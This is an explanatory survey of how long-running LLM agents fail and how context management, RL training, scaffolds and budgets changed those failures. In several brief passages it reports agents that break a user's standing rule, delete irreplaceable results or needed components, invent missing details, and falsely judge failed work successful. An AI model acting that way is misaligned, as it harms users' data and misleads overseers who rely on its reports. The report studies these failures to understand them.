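The simplest scaffold of 2023 dropped the earliest actions, which is a poor choice because an agent's first steps often establish where the files are and what the task involves. By 2024, METR was cutting actions from the middle instead. In its evaluation of GPT-4o, the scaffold always kept the task instructions, the first few actions and the most recent few. It also shortened long tool outputs, more aggressively once the agent had used half of its token budget. The transcripts contain notes on where the scaffold had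 saved a tool's output, so the agent could choose to look up what was missing. The prompt always included the agent's goal and current position, but the agent could repeat an experiment from step 40 at step 80 because neither the experiment nor its result was still in the prompt.

Longer context windows let agents run for more steps before older text had to be cut. The seven models in a benchmark from February 2026 had windows of between 130,000 and about a million tokens, compared with 32,000 for the larger GPT-4 window in 2023. But the model processes the whole history at every step, so the amount of text processed grows faster than the number of steps. At 500 tokens per step, a 400-step run has 25 times as many steps as a 16-step run but processes almost 600 times as much text, about 40 million tokens.

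Notes kept in files survive however much of the agent's context is cut. The agent writes down a password, a plan or a list of failed attempts, and rereads the file when needed. Claude Plays Pokémon depended on such notes from the start. However, the agent has to recognise what will matter later and remember to check the notes.

Compaction does some of this work for the agent. When the history reaches a set length, the scaffold has the model summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary. The agent then continues with a nearly empty context window. If the summary omits a detail, later compactions can't restore it, so it stays out of the prompt unless the agent finds it again.

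Folding compacts an agent's history one subtask at a time. In Context-Folding, a design that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, the agent starts a separate branch for a subtask, such as finding which function causes a bug. When the agent finishes the subtask, the scaffold collapses the branch into a short summary and returns the agent to the main history. Forty steps of searching might become one sentence naming the function. This is less risky than summarising at an arbitrary moment, because the agent has a better idea of which results matter once a subtask is done.

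*AgentFold* (2025) used a similar idea for web research. Over 100 turns, the agent's average context grew from about 3,500 tokens to 7,000. By then, an agent that kept everything had a context over 84,000 tokens larger, so AgentFold achieved a reduction of about 92%. These figures don't measure whether the summaries kept the information the agent needed.

OpenAI went further by training the model itself to work with compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), published on 19 November, introduced a coding model that compacts its session whenever it approaches the limit of its window, and repeats this until the task is done. OpenAI called it its first model "natively trained" to operate across several windows and said it had worked on internal tasks for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't explain the training, but OpenAI could have rewarded the model for finishing tasks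 that span several compactions. A summary that omitted something essential would then tend to lead to a failed run, so the model would become less likely to write summaries like it.

The announcement also gives no figure for how much information a compaction loses. The new model scored 58.1% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 52.8% for its predecessor, but OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort. Many of those tasks may also have been too short to need compaction.

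A developer can instead train a separate model to manage the agent's context. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) did this for research agents that search a fixed collection of documents. Without instructions on what to record, its manager, AdaCoM, learned to keep a record of the task's requirements, the search's progress and earlier attempts, and to delete unhelpful tool results. With AdaCoM, an agent based on the model Kimi reached its step limit much less often. A record of failed searches helps with looping as well as forgetting, since an agent is less likely to repeat a search when its context shows that the search failed.

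### Early evidence that a longer window was not enough

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models often missed information in the middle of a long text but found the same information near the beginning or end. *MIRAGE* (2026) cites it along with later tests in which models could effectively use far less text than their advertised windows allowed. It also cites work by Levy and colleagues in which extra text made models reason worse even when they could still find the evidence. METR's practice of cutting the middle may have hurt its agents' performance less than it seems, because they might not have made much use of that text anyway.

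Vending-Bench, which the testing company Andon Labs published in February 2025, showed a similar problem in agents. Each agent ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In some runs, even good models forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so overflow was probably not the main cause.

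A successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than the top models on the leaderboard. Vending Times reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a competitive version, with $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the estimate is for a business without these rivals, one of which proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. A bank balance also doesn't show whether an agent forgot an order or just set its prices badly, so neither version establishes when agents stopped forgetting.

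Comparing long runs with short ones doesn't show whether a long history causes failures either. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, one small model had an average context of 64,700 tokens in failed runs and 45,600 in successful ones. The extra text might have caused the failures, but an agent that is already stuck also produces extra text. On SWE-bench Pro, another model had longer contexts in its successful runs. Researchers have to control the length of the history themselves to measure its effect.

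### Web agents with a long past

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts. The first part might be to find hotels near a particular airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". The researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The agent then had to look back past these records to find out which airport the user meant. The history stayed inside the model's context window, so nothing had to be cut or summarised.

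The four models succeeded 40–50% of the time with no unrelated tasks in between, but in long histories success fell below 10% in the worst cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Much of the drop came as soon as the researchers inserted any unrelated tasks, so length alone can't explain it. They also moved the browser to the last page of the last unrelated task, so the agent had to find its way back to the right website, which it didn't need to do without the interruptions. Many agents never did, and usually carried on with the most recent task. For example, one agent kept looking for restaurants on Yelp when it should have been looking for a theme-park map.

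Chung and colleagues recorded whether each agent returned to the right site and whether it then completed the task. The next table gives percentages of runs, combined across history lengths.

| Model | Completed the task | Found the right site but failed | Never found the right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.1 | 26.9 | 48.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Llama 4 (up to 75,000 tokens) | 17.1 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
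| GPT-4.1 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |

Once Claude had found the right site, it completed the task 48% of the time, about as often as agents did with no interruptions. Its main problem was remembering what it had been doing. GPT-4.1 completed only 25% of tasks after finding the site, so it also had trouble with the steps that followed. An agent could find the right site and still not remember everything it needed. One returned to the correct cruise company but forgot which route the user wanted, ran a general search and stopped.

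The researchers also tried asking the model to summarise the history relevant to the current task before it chose an action. This helped three of the models modestly at 150,000 tokens. In a few runs, the agent carried on with the wrong task even though its summary contained the right information.

All four models came out in the first half of 2025, and the study used only 56 tasks, so it provides little evidence about the best agents of late 2026. However, the reasoning model's smaller decline suggests that better models can reduce the problem without changes to the scaffold.

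### LOCA-bench and the agents that stopped looking

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested newer models on tasks that filled the context window with relevant material. They took 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and generated versions with the same instructions but different amounts of data. A version's "environment description length" is the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything it needed. Each model attempted 75 versions at each length, and a script checked the results.

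| Model | Context window | Success at 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Context-window overflow explains part of the decline for models with smaller windows. Claude and DeepSeek sometimes had to call tools again to recover data that the scaffold had cut. Overflow explains very little of Gemini's decline, since its runs at the 128K level averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of what its window could hold. Its success rate at that level was a third of its rate at 8K.

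Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to growing context, but the longer versions also contain more work, with more exams to copy and more products to check. If an agent handles each item correctly 99% of the time, it gets all ten items right in 90% of runs but all 100 right in only 37%, even with a perfect memory. The benchmark can't fully separate this effect from forgetting.

The transcripts contain clear cases of agents garbling information or failing to use it. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Another was told to keep an existing file's format but invented its own column names without opening the file.

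Agents also stopped exploring too early. They made more tool calls as the amount of data grew, but beyond 96,000 tokens most models stopped increasing their calls even though much more was left to read. In one task, an agent had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and ended the run, although the shop had more than 200. Zeng and colleagues think this premature stopping happened because the long output led the agent to treat those 100 products as the whole catalogue. An evaluator who saw only the empty results file could easily mistake the failure for poor searching or poor memory.

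The team then tested several ways of managing context at the 128K level.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Notes in memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Reports of remaining window space | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

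With compaction, DeepSeek and Gemini each completed two more of the 75 tasks and GPT-5.2 completed two fewer, differences that could easily be due to luck. Compaction was barely tested on Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the scaffold compacted only at 200,000 tokens and their ordinary runs averaged about 101,000 and 141,000, so many probably never reached the threshold. DeepSeek's runs did reach its lower threshold of 100,000. Compaction let DeepSeek continue far beyond its context window, and its average run grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, but it completed only two more tasks.

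Notes helped the two stronger models but not DeepSeek, which fits the idea that an agent has to be able to pick out what is worth writing down. Calling tools from code was the only method that gave all three a sizeable gain. The model writes a short program that fetches every page of the catalogue, rather than stopping after the first, checks each product and returns only the matches. Most of the data never enters the prompt, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

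Claude Opus 4.5's success rate also rose with this method, from 34.0% to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of it. But it fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's full agent scaffold, which includes compaction and sub-agents, both meant to save context. Claude started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context on their useless reports, and then made up some of the missing details.

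### How much of the decline is memory?

HORIZON, from April 2026, has separate labels for information that has left the prompt ("memory limitation") and information that the model ignores ("catastrophic forgetting"). The definitions overlap, because the second also mentions constraints that drift out of the active context, so the labels don't reliably show which problem is more common. Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to these two categories and false assumptions combined, which means memory problems account for at most that share. Planning mistakes and other errors during the run make up most of the rest.

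Agents can fail on long tasks for reasons other than memory, as the robot tasks in HORIZON show. The agent had to plan movements for two simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 7.4% on the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. But the agent wrote each plan in one go, with the objects' positions and the available movements listed in the prompt, so it had no long history to forget. The decline looks much like the one for web agents, but it must have a different cause.

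Wang and colleagues also describe a case from a study of OpenClaw, an agent system that handles email. A user told an agent at the start of a session never to reply to outsiders. After hundreds of turns of routine internal messages, a polite enquiry arrived from outside, and the agent answered it even though the instruction was still in its context window. Safety rules are especially vulnerable to this kind of forgetting because a user often states them once at the start, and they may not matter again for hours.

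### What the models of 2026 could remember

The latest results come mostly from developers and from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had struggled to learn during a game partly because the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn and cut the oldest history as the game went on. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutting with compaction. According to Agentpedia, a guide to coding agents, the score tripled on the public set of games and the model produced a sixth as much output. Both changes would be expected if the agent no longer had to work out the same rules repeatedly.

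Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, showed a similar gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% in a scaffold where the model chose which notes to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. The second was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both comparisons changed two things at once, so they don't show how much compaction contributed.

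OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, published at the model's launch, announced a new way for the company's coding agent to preserve and retrieve context when the context window fills. Earlier models had relied on summaries. Retrieval makes a bad summary less harmful, because the agent can go back to the original text and recover a detail the summary left out, provided it detects that something is missing.

Overflow is therefore the only cause whose fix can plausibly be dated. Users were complaining about Auto-GPT's memory in April 2023, and OpenAI released its first model trained for compaction in November 2025, about 31 months later. By then, longer context windows had dealt with overflow on most shorter tasks. The date relies on OpenAI's account of its own model. Small models can still get into loops after their windows fill.

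Models have also become much better at finding a fact in a long prompt. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. This task is harder than finding one fact in the middle of a much shorter text, which models often failed to do in 2023.

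Using a fact at the right moment is a different skill from retrieving it when asked, and METR counted it as a real limit of the models in 2024. The newest models in LOCA-bench, from December 2025, still failed most of the tasks with 128,000 tokens of data. Astra may do much better, but we can't infer that from its needle score, because the question in a needle test specifies what to look for. When an agent is about to delete an index on the payments tables, nothing prompts it to search its history for a rule against doing so. Astra's missing door lock in ASIWorld may have been this kind of lapse.

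## What fixed the failures: training, scaffolds and larger budgets

Most of the improvements described so far have more than one possible cause. When looping fell between GPT-4 and o1, for example, METR had also changed the scaffold. To find out what fixed a failure, researchers have to change only the training, only the scaffold or only the budget. The few studies that do this suggest that training accounted for most of the improvement, and that the scaffold matters most on long tasks.

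### METR's experiment with one base model

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) reported an experiment that kept the pretrained model fixed. METR compared GPT-4 before any post-training with the versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023, all in the same basic scaffold. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first adopted OpenAI's format for chat and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

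The agents attempted 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions, with a budget of 500,000 tokens each.

| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 version, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 version, best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's scaffold work added eight points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would be about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so better scaffolding might have added nothing, or more than half as much as post-training did.

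A bad scaffold could clearly make an agent perform worse. With the same model, Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct, a popular design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold.

METR gave several reasons to distrust the exact numbers. It excluded some kinds of task because a later GPT-4 agent had never succeeded on a sample of them, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents of about that ability. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more effort might have narrowed the first gap. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and never trained it on human demonstrations of agent work, so someone with full access might have improved its performance much more.

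METR tested better scaffolds only on a model that already followed instructions, and one that didn't might have gained less from the same tools. The experiment also measured only success, so we can't tell from it which failures the post-training fixed.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had reported larger gains from scaffolds. They used published results to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. For an elaborate agent scaffold on a programming benchmark, they estimated more than ten times as much. However, they compared the agent with a model that wrote an answer directly, while METR compared one agent with a better one. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training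 compute, and most of the fine-tuned models needed no more compute to run afterwards.

### How reinforcement learning on long tasks works

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe this kind of training in detail. They work at Surge AI, whose experts wrote 1,700 programming tasks for the purpose, and they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. The process had six steps:

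1. *Environment.* The trainer gives the agent an isolated computer and a task, such as adding a feature to an existing program. The agent never sees the tests for the new feature.
2. *Full runs.* The agent attempts each task eight times, from beginning to end.
3. *Outcome reward.* Tests examine the final state of the computer. The reward is the share of the requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent broke any existing behaviour that the tests cover.
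4. *Comparison.* The trainer subtracts the average reward of the eight runs from each run's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. This gives the run's advantage.
5. *Credit.* Everything the model wrote during a run gets that run's advantage, because the trainer doesn't know which actions helped.
6. *Update.* The trainer adjusts the model so that the text of runs with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely. A cap limits how far each update can go.

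Suppose the eight rewards for a task are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.31 and their standard deviation is 0.32. The runs that scored 0 get an advantage of −0.96, those that scored 0.25 get −0.19, those that scored 0.5 get +0.58, and the complete solution gets +2.12.

Partial rewards help most on hard tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from eight runs that all have the same result. That happens 43% of the time if each run has a 10% chance of success, and 66% of the time if the chance is 5%. Partial rewards give a higher score to a run that did half the work than to one that did a quarter. They also discourage premature stopping, because an agent that stops to wait for a reply will usually have passed fewer tests than one that kept working.

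Assigning credit to whole runs is crude because it also rewards the mistakes in successful runs. If an agent repeats a failed command six times and then solves the task, the update makes all six repetitions more likely. Training can still reduce looping, but it takes many runs. If agents loop in 20% of the above-average runs and 60% of the below-average ones, the updates discourage looping more often than they encourage it. Loops can also hinder training. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that they waste the agent's limited steps and can reinforce unproductive behaviour.

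One response is to reward individual steps, but researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome can be enough, even on long tasks. It attributes the instability of earlier attempts to training runs that differed too much from what the agent must do when deployed.

Training details can also weaken the effect on loops. Mehta and colleagues left any run that hit a length limit out of the training update. An agent that looped until it reached the limit therefore received no penalty, so the training could discourage loops only in runs that ended some other way.

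Other mistakes go uncorrected in training because the reward does not cover them. The tests examined the computer, not the agent's final message, so a false claim of success carried no penalty beyond the one for failing the tests. And 700 of the 1,700 tasks had no separate tests of existing behaviour. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that deleted the only copy of weeks of results in a run that the benchmark scored as solved. Training on that score would have made similar deletions more likely.

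### Failure rates before and after training

Mehta and colleagues report higher scores on all six benchmarks they tried. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in real programs, the model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it rose from one task in 20 to five in 20. The median length of a DeepSWE run also fell from 150 steps to 98.

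Before training, most failed DeepSWE runs were near misses, with the median run passing 86% of its target tests. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the agent put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. The researchers found four recurring problems before training:

- The agent dropped a requirement.
- It tested only the cases its own code was built around.
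- It broke something that already worked.
- It checked its work against a false assumption.

The trained agent avoided all four problems in the compared runs. But the comparison used tasks that only the trained agent had solved, so its runs were bound to look better. The paper doesn't report how common the problems were across all runs before and after training.

*AgentRL* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, does report rates. On the household tasks that had caused so much looping in AgentBench, the share of runs that reached the turn limit fell from 68% to 7.4% after training, and the share that ended normally rose from 7.0% to 92.6%. In one task, which was to put a saltshaker in a drawer, the untrained agent kept trying invalid actions and searching cabinets without looking on the countertops. It failed all four attempts, while the trained agent succeeded in all four.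 Not all the runs that reached the limit were loops, but a fall this large probably reflects much less looping.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of looping. It counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The agents worked on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and summarised their history whenever it exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

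This early summarising made looping much more common. To find out why, the researchers copied 300 histories and deleted the record of the agent's latest call from each copy. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was there and 48.8% of the time when it was missing. Missing records weren't the only cause, since in about a quarter of the runs the agent repeated a call that was still in its prompt verbatim.

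DeLoop trains the model on its own loops. For each repeated call, it finds the first later action in the same run that was different and not a repeat. It then trains the model to prefer that action in the situation where the model had looped. This requires no information about whether the run succeeded. The table compares DeLoop with methods that do use it, all on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Agent | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
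|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Untrained, summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Trained to imitate successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Trained to prefer successful runs over failed ones | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
| Trained with DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning that penalized each repeated call also helped, but it left a loop rate of 15.0%, about two and a half times DeLoop's. So training can greatly reduce looping, especially if it targets loops directly.

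But the number of tasks solved hardly changed. In the untrained agent, 85% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 68% of runs without one. If loops caused that whole difference, removing them from 51 runs in every 100 should have raised success by about nine points, but it rose by 0.8. With 300 tasks, chance could have hidden a gain of several points, but many of the loops probably occurred because the agent couldn't find a useful next step.

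The ninefold fall in the loop rate also overstates the change, because the trained agent took a third as many steps and so had fewer chances to loop. For a run of average length, the chance of a first loop at each step fell from about 5.5% to 1.3%. The shorter runs may mean that the agent worked more directly or that it learned to give up where it used to loop, and the flat success rate is compatible with both.

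Larger models gained more from the same training. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose by a similar amount. A stronger model is more likely to have a useful alternative to try once it stops repeating itself.

There is less evidence on error recovery. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on shorter and longer example runs. On 36 tasks, the number of successful runs in which the agent made an error and fixed it rose from 27 with the shortest examples to 42 with the longest. The number that succeeded because the agent anticipated the problem rose from 42 to 54. Recoveries therefore increased somewhat faster than successes through anticipation, but much of the increase in recoveries came from the agent succeeding more often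 overall.

Training doesn't reliably eliminate looping in small models. *Endless Terminals* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on automatically generated command-line tasks. Its best 8-billion-parameter model solved only 6.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Loops accounted for 39% of the failures examined, and running out of turns for another 26%. After a first error, 49% of the commands in successful runs were distinct, compared with 18% in looping runs.

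### Why scaffolds matter on some tasks and not others

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 tasks, including customer service, email and calendar work, in three commercial or open-source scaffolds (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara). The researchers conclude that the choice of scaffold changed a model's average score by at most two or three points, although their results show a difference of 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The types of failure hardly changed either. For example, repeated calls made up 20.7% to 22.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, depending on the scaffold. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a scaffold and so has little reason to understate how much scaffolds matter.

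Some differences between scaffolds were larger than the differences in their averages. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, scored 86.0 on the email tasks in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain. The scaffolds also had few chances to differ, because all three used the same instructions and tools, and the average task required only about two rounds of tool calls.

A larger change to the scaffold had a bigger effect. The researchers had another model check every tool call in LlamaIndex before it ran and send the agent an explanation if something looked wrong. DeepSeek's score rose by 7.7 points, twice the largest difference between scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures.

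Suvarna and colleagues found larger differences on command-line tasks, which take many more steps. Each figure is the average score over three trials on the same 100 tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Terminus 2 | vanillux2agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.0% | 40.1% | 43.1% | 25.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 57.7% | 47.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8% | 84.2% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

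No scaffold was best for all three models. Terminus 2 gave the strongest model its highest score and Tmax-9B its lowest. Terminus 2 requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal in a strict format, which Suvarna and colleagues think is too demanding for small models. OpenHands offers more tools than the minimal scaffolds, but Qwen3.5-9B did much worse with it. An evaluator who tested only one scaffold could easily blame the model for a failure caused by a poor match between model and scaffold.

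GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are even further apart. Only the higher-scoring scaffold preserved the model's reasoning, and an agent that loses its reasoning partway through a game may have to work out the rules again. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

These results are compatible with the small differences in *Guardian Agent Bench*. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time with one scaffold and 99% with another, and one wrong step ruins the task. On a two-step task, the agent would succeed 99.8% of the time with the first scaffold and 98.0% with the second. On a 100-step task, it would succeed 90% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. Long tasks also involve more choices in how the scaffold works, such as what it keeps when the history grows. On a two-step task everything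 fits in the prompt, so scaffolds with the same instructions and tools give the model nearly the same text.

How a scaffold presents results can matter as much as what it stores. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs for simulated robots, watched them fail and revised them. The final programs succeeded 25% of the time when agents got feedback on each attempt as a whole, 36% when they got it on every movement, and 52% when they got it on each meaningful stage, such as locating or grasping an object.

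The stage-by-stage feedback helped most when the visible failure had an earlier cause. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench, and the agent kept changing the final reaching movement, but the failure came from a wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Feedback on each stage exposed this, and success rose from 7% to 90%. On packing syringes, however, the stage-by-stage feedback did worse, with 50% success compared with 90% for the simplest feedback.

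How much a scaffold's feedback helps also depends on how well the model can fix the mistakes it reveals. In another part of the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra started with similar programs, which succeeded 45% and 43% of the time. After two rounds of identical feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Astra 48%.

### More budget or a different prompt

Some of the improvement since 2023 came from letting agents run for longer. Whether this helps depends on why they were failing. In the ARC Evals experiment, success had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have done little for those agents. Running for longer could do more for the o1 agent in PaperBench, which had been stopping with useful work still to do.

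Benkraouda and colleagues tested this directly on their program-analysis puzzles. They took runs that had failed for a particular reason, changed only the limit or instruction that seemed responsible, and reran them.

| Model | Reason for the failure | Change | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Gave up | Prompt to persist | 15% of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ran out of money | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 14% of 28 |
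| GPT-5 | Ran out of money | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 10% of 29 |
| GPT-5 | Reached the planning limit | Limit raised from 30 rounds to 50 | 11% of 9 |

The last figure represents a single puzzle. The others may be too high, because some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded by luck on a second try with no changes. The agents that still failed either used up the larger allowance or reached the next limit. Codex, for instance, stopped giving up and reached the planning limit instead.

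Changing the prompt had mixed results. On the easier puzzles, it made almost no difference. On the harder ones, prompts that made the agent state its reasoning before each action raised GPT-5.4's success from 33.9% to 45.8%, while a prompt to keep a running list of facts and open questions lowered it to 27.1%. The same list prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's success from 48.3% to 55.2%. More reasoning effort didn't always help either. On a subset of the harder puzzles, Opus did best at the lowest setting.

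Another way to use a larger budget is to make many attempts and choose one, which can make a small model look much stronger. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Suvarna and colleagues found that Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts, almost exactly GLM-5.2's success rate on a single attempt. But this only helps if the successful attempt can be identified. On the easier set of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.0% at least once in 32 attempts, but when it judged its own attempts, it chose a successful one for only 54.2% of the tasks. GLM-5.2, judging the same attempts, chose a successful one for 64.6%. On one task, Qwen judged 31 of its 32 attempts to be successes when only one was.

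Larger budgets can make up for failures that happen by chance, as long as the agent or a separate checker can recognise success, but they do little for an agent that doesn't understand the task.

### Does publishing a failure speed its repair?

Developers can use a published list of failures to decide what to work on. People who studied agents for their possible dangers were therefore concerned that publishing such a list could help developers build more capable agents sooner.

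ARC Evals discussed this risk when it published its 2023 study. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, had told the team that a description of its evaluations in the *GPT-4 System Card* had inspired him. The team thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway. LangChain, for example, had appeared independently before the team made any of its work public. ARC Evals withheld some material but published the rest, hoping that better evaluations would help society identify dangerous models before they could cause a catastrophe.

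This is good evidence that publishing an evaluation can influence people who build agents, but it doesn't show that publishing a failure gets it fixed. Richards took up the idea of an autonomous agent, and his program then became known for looping.

The main objection to withholding such findings is that developers can see the same failures in their own logs. A looping agent wastes its user's money and leaves an obvious record, so the company that runs the model has a reason to fix the problem and the data to do it. The timing partly supports this, since OpenAI had released the GPT-4 version that scored 30% in METR's experiment by June 2023, before WebArena documented in July how often GPT-4 gave up. But OpenAI had also seen the preliminary evaluation before GPT-4's release, so outside evaluators could have influenced OpenAI without publishing anything.

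Publication probably matters more to researchers without access to a large company's logs. *DeLoop* cites AgentBench's finding that agents often ran out of turns because they repeated themselves. Suvarna and colleagues borrowed their failure categories from the developers of Terminal-Bench. Once researchers also publish a method, others can apply it to any model with public weights, using little compute. Chen and colleagues needed only 8,000 pairs of actions and one pass of fine-tuning to reduce Qwen3-8B's looping, and they plan to release their code.

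No one has compared how long published and unpublished failures took to fix, and doing so would be hard because unpublished failures usually have no public date. Among the failures that researchers published in 2023, exact repetition became rare in strong models within about 20 months, while mistakes that produce no error message were still common in 2026. Developers can detect repetition with a few lines of code and penalise it in training, but they can penalise a silent mistake only if someone has written a test that catches it. This difference explains the order in which failures were fixed better than their publication dates do.

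### The costs of persistence

The simplest problem with agents that keep going is waste. In Benkraouda and colleagues' experiments, failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones, and most attempts to make agents persist only increased the resources used by runs that still failed.

Persistent agents can also do more damage than agents that give up at the first obstacle, because they may remove something the user needed or work around a deliberate restriction. A reward for finishing the task encourages this unless it also penalises the damage.

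Mehta and colleagues describe a mild case. The agent had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing how the site looked or recorded visits. Before their training, the agent stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and it judged the deletion harmless in its final review. After the training, it first noted what had to stay and then found a solution that kept both components. Their reward probably helped, because the agent got no credit if it broke even one protected behaviour, but the reward can protect only behaviour that someone has thought to test.

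Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to take a harmful shortcut. If it takes one every 10,000 steps on average, about 1% of 100-step runs and about 10% of 1,000-step runs will include one.

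## Which failures evaluators expected to be fixable in 2024, and what happened

By early 2024, evaluators had watched GPT-4 agents fail for a year and had begun to form views about which failures would be easy to fix. METR set out its views that March in guidelines for testing agents' dangerous capabilities. The guidelines sort failures by how hard they are to fix, so they serve as a rough forecast that can be checked against later results.

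### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

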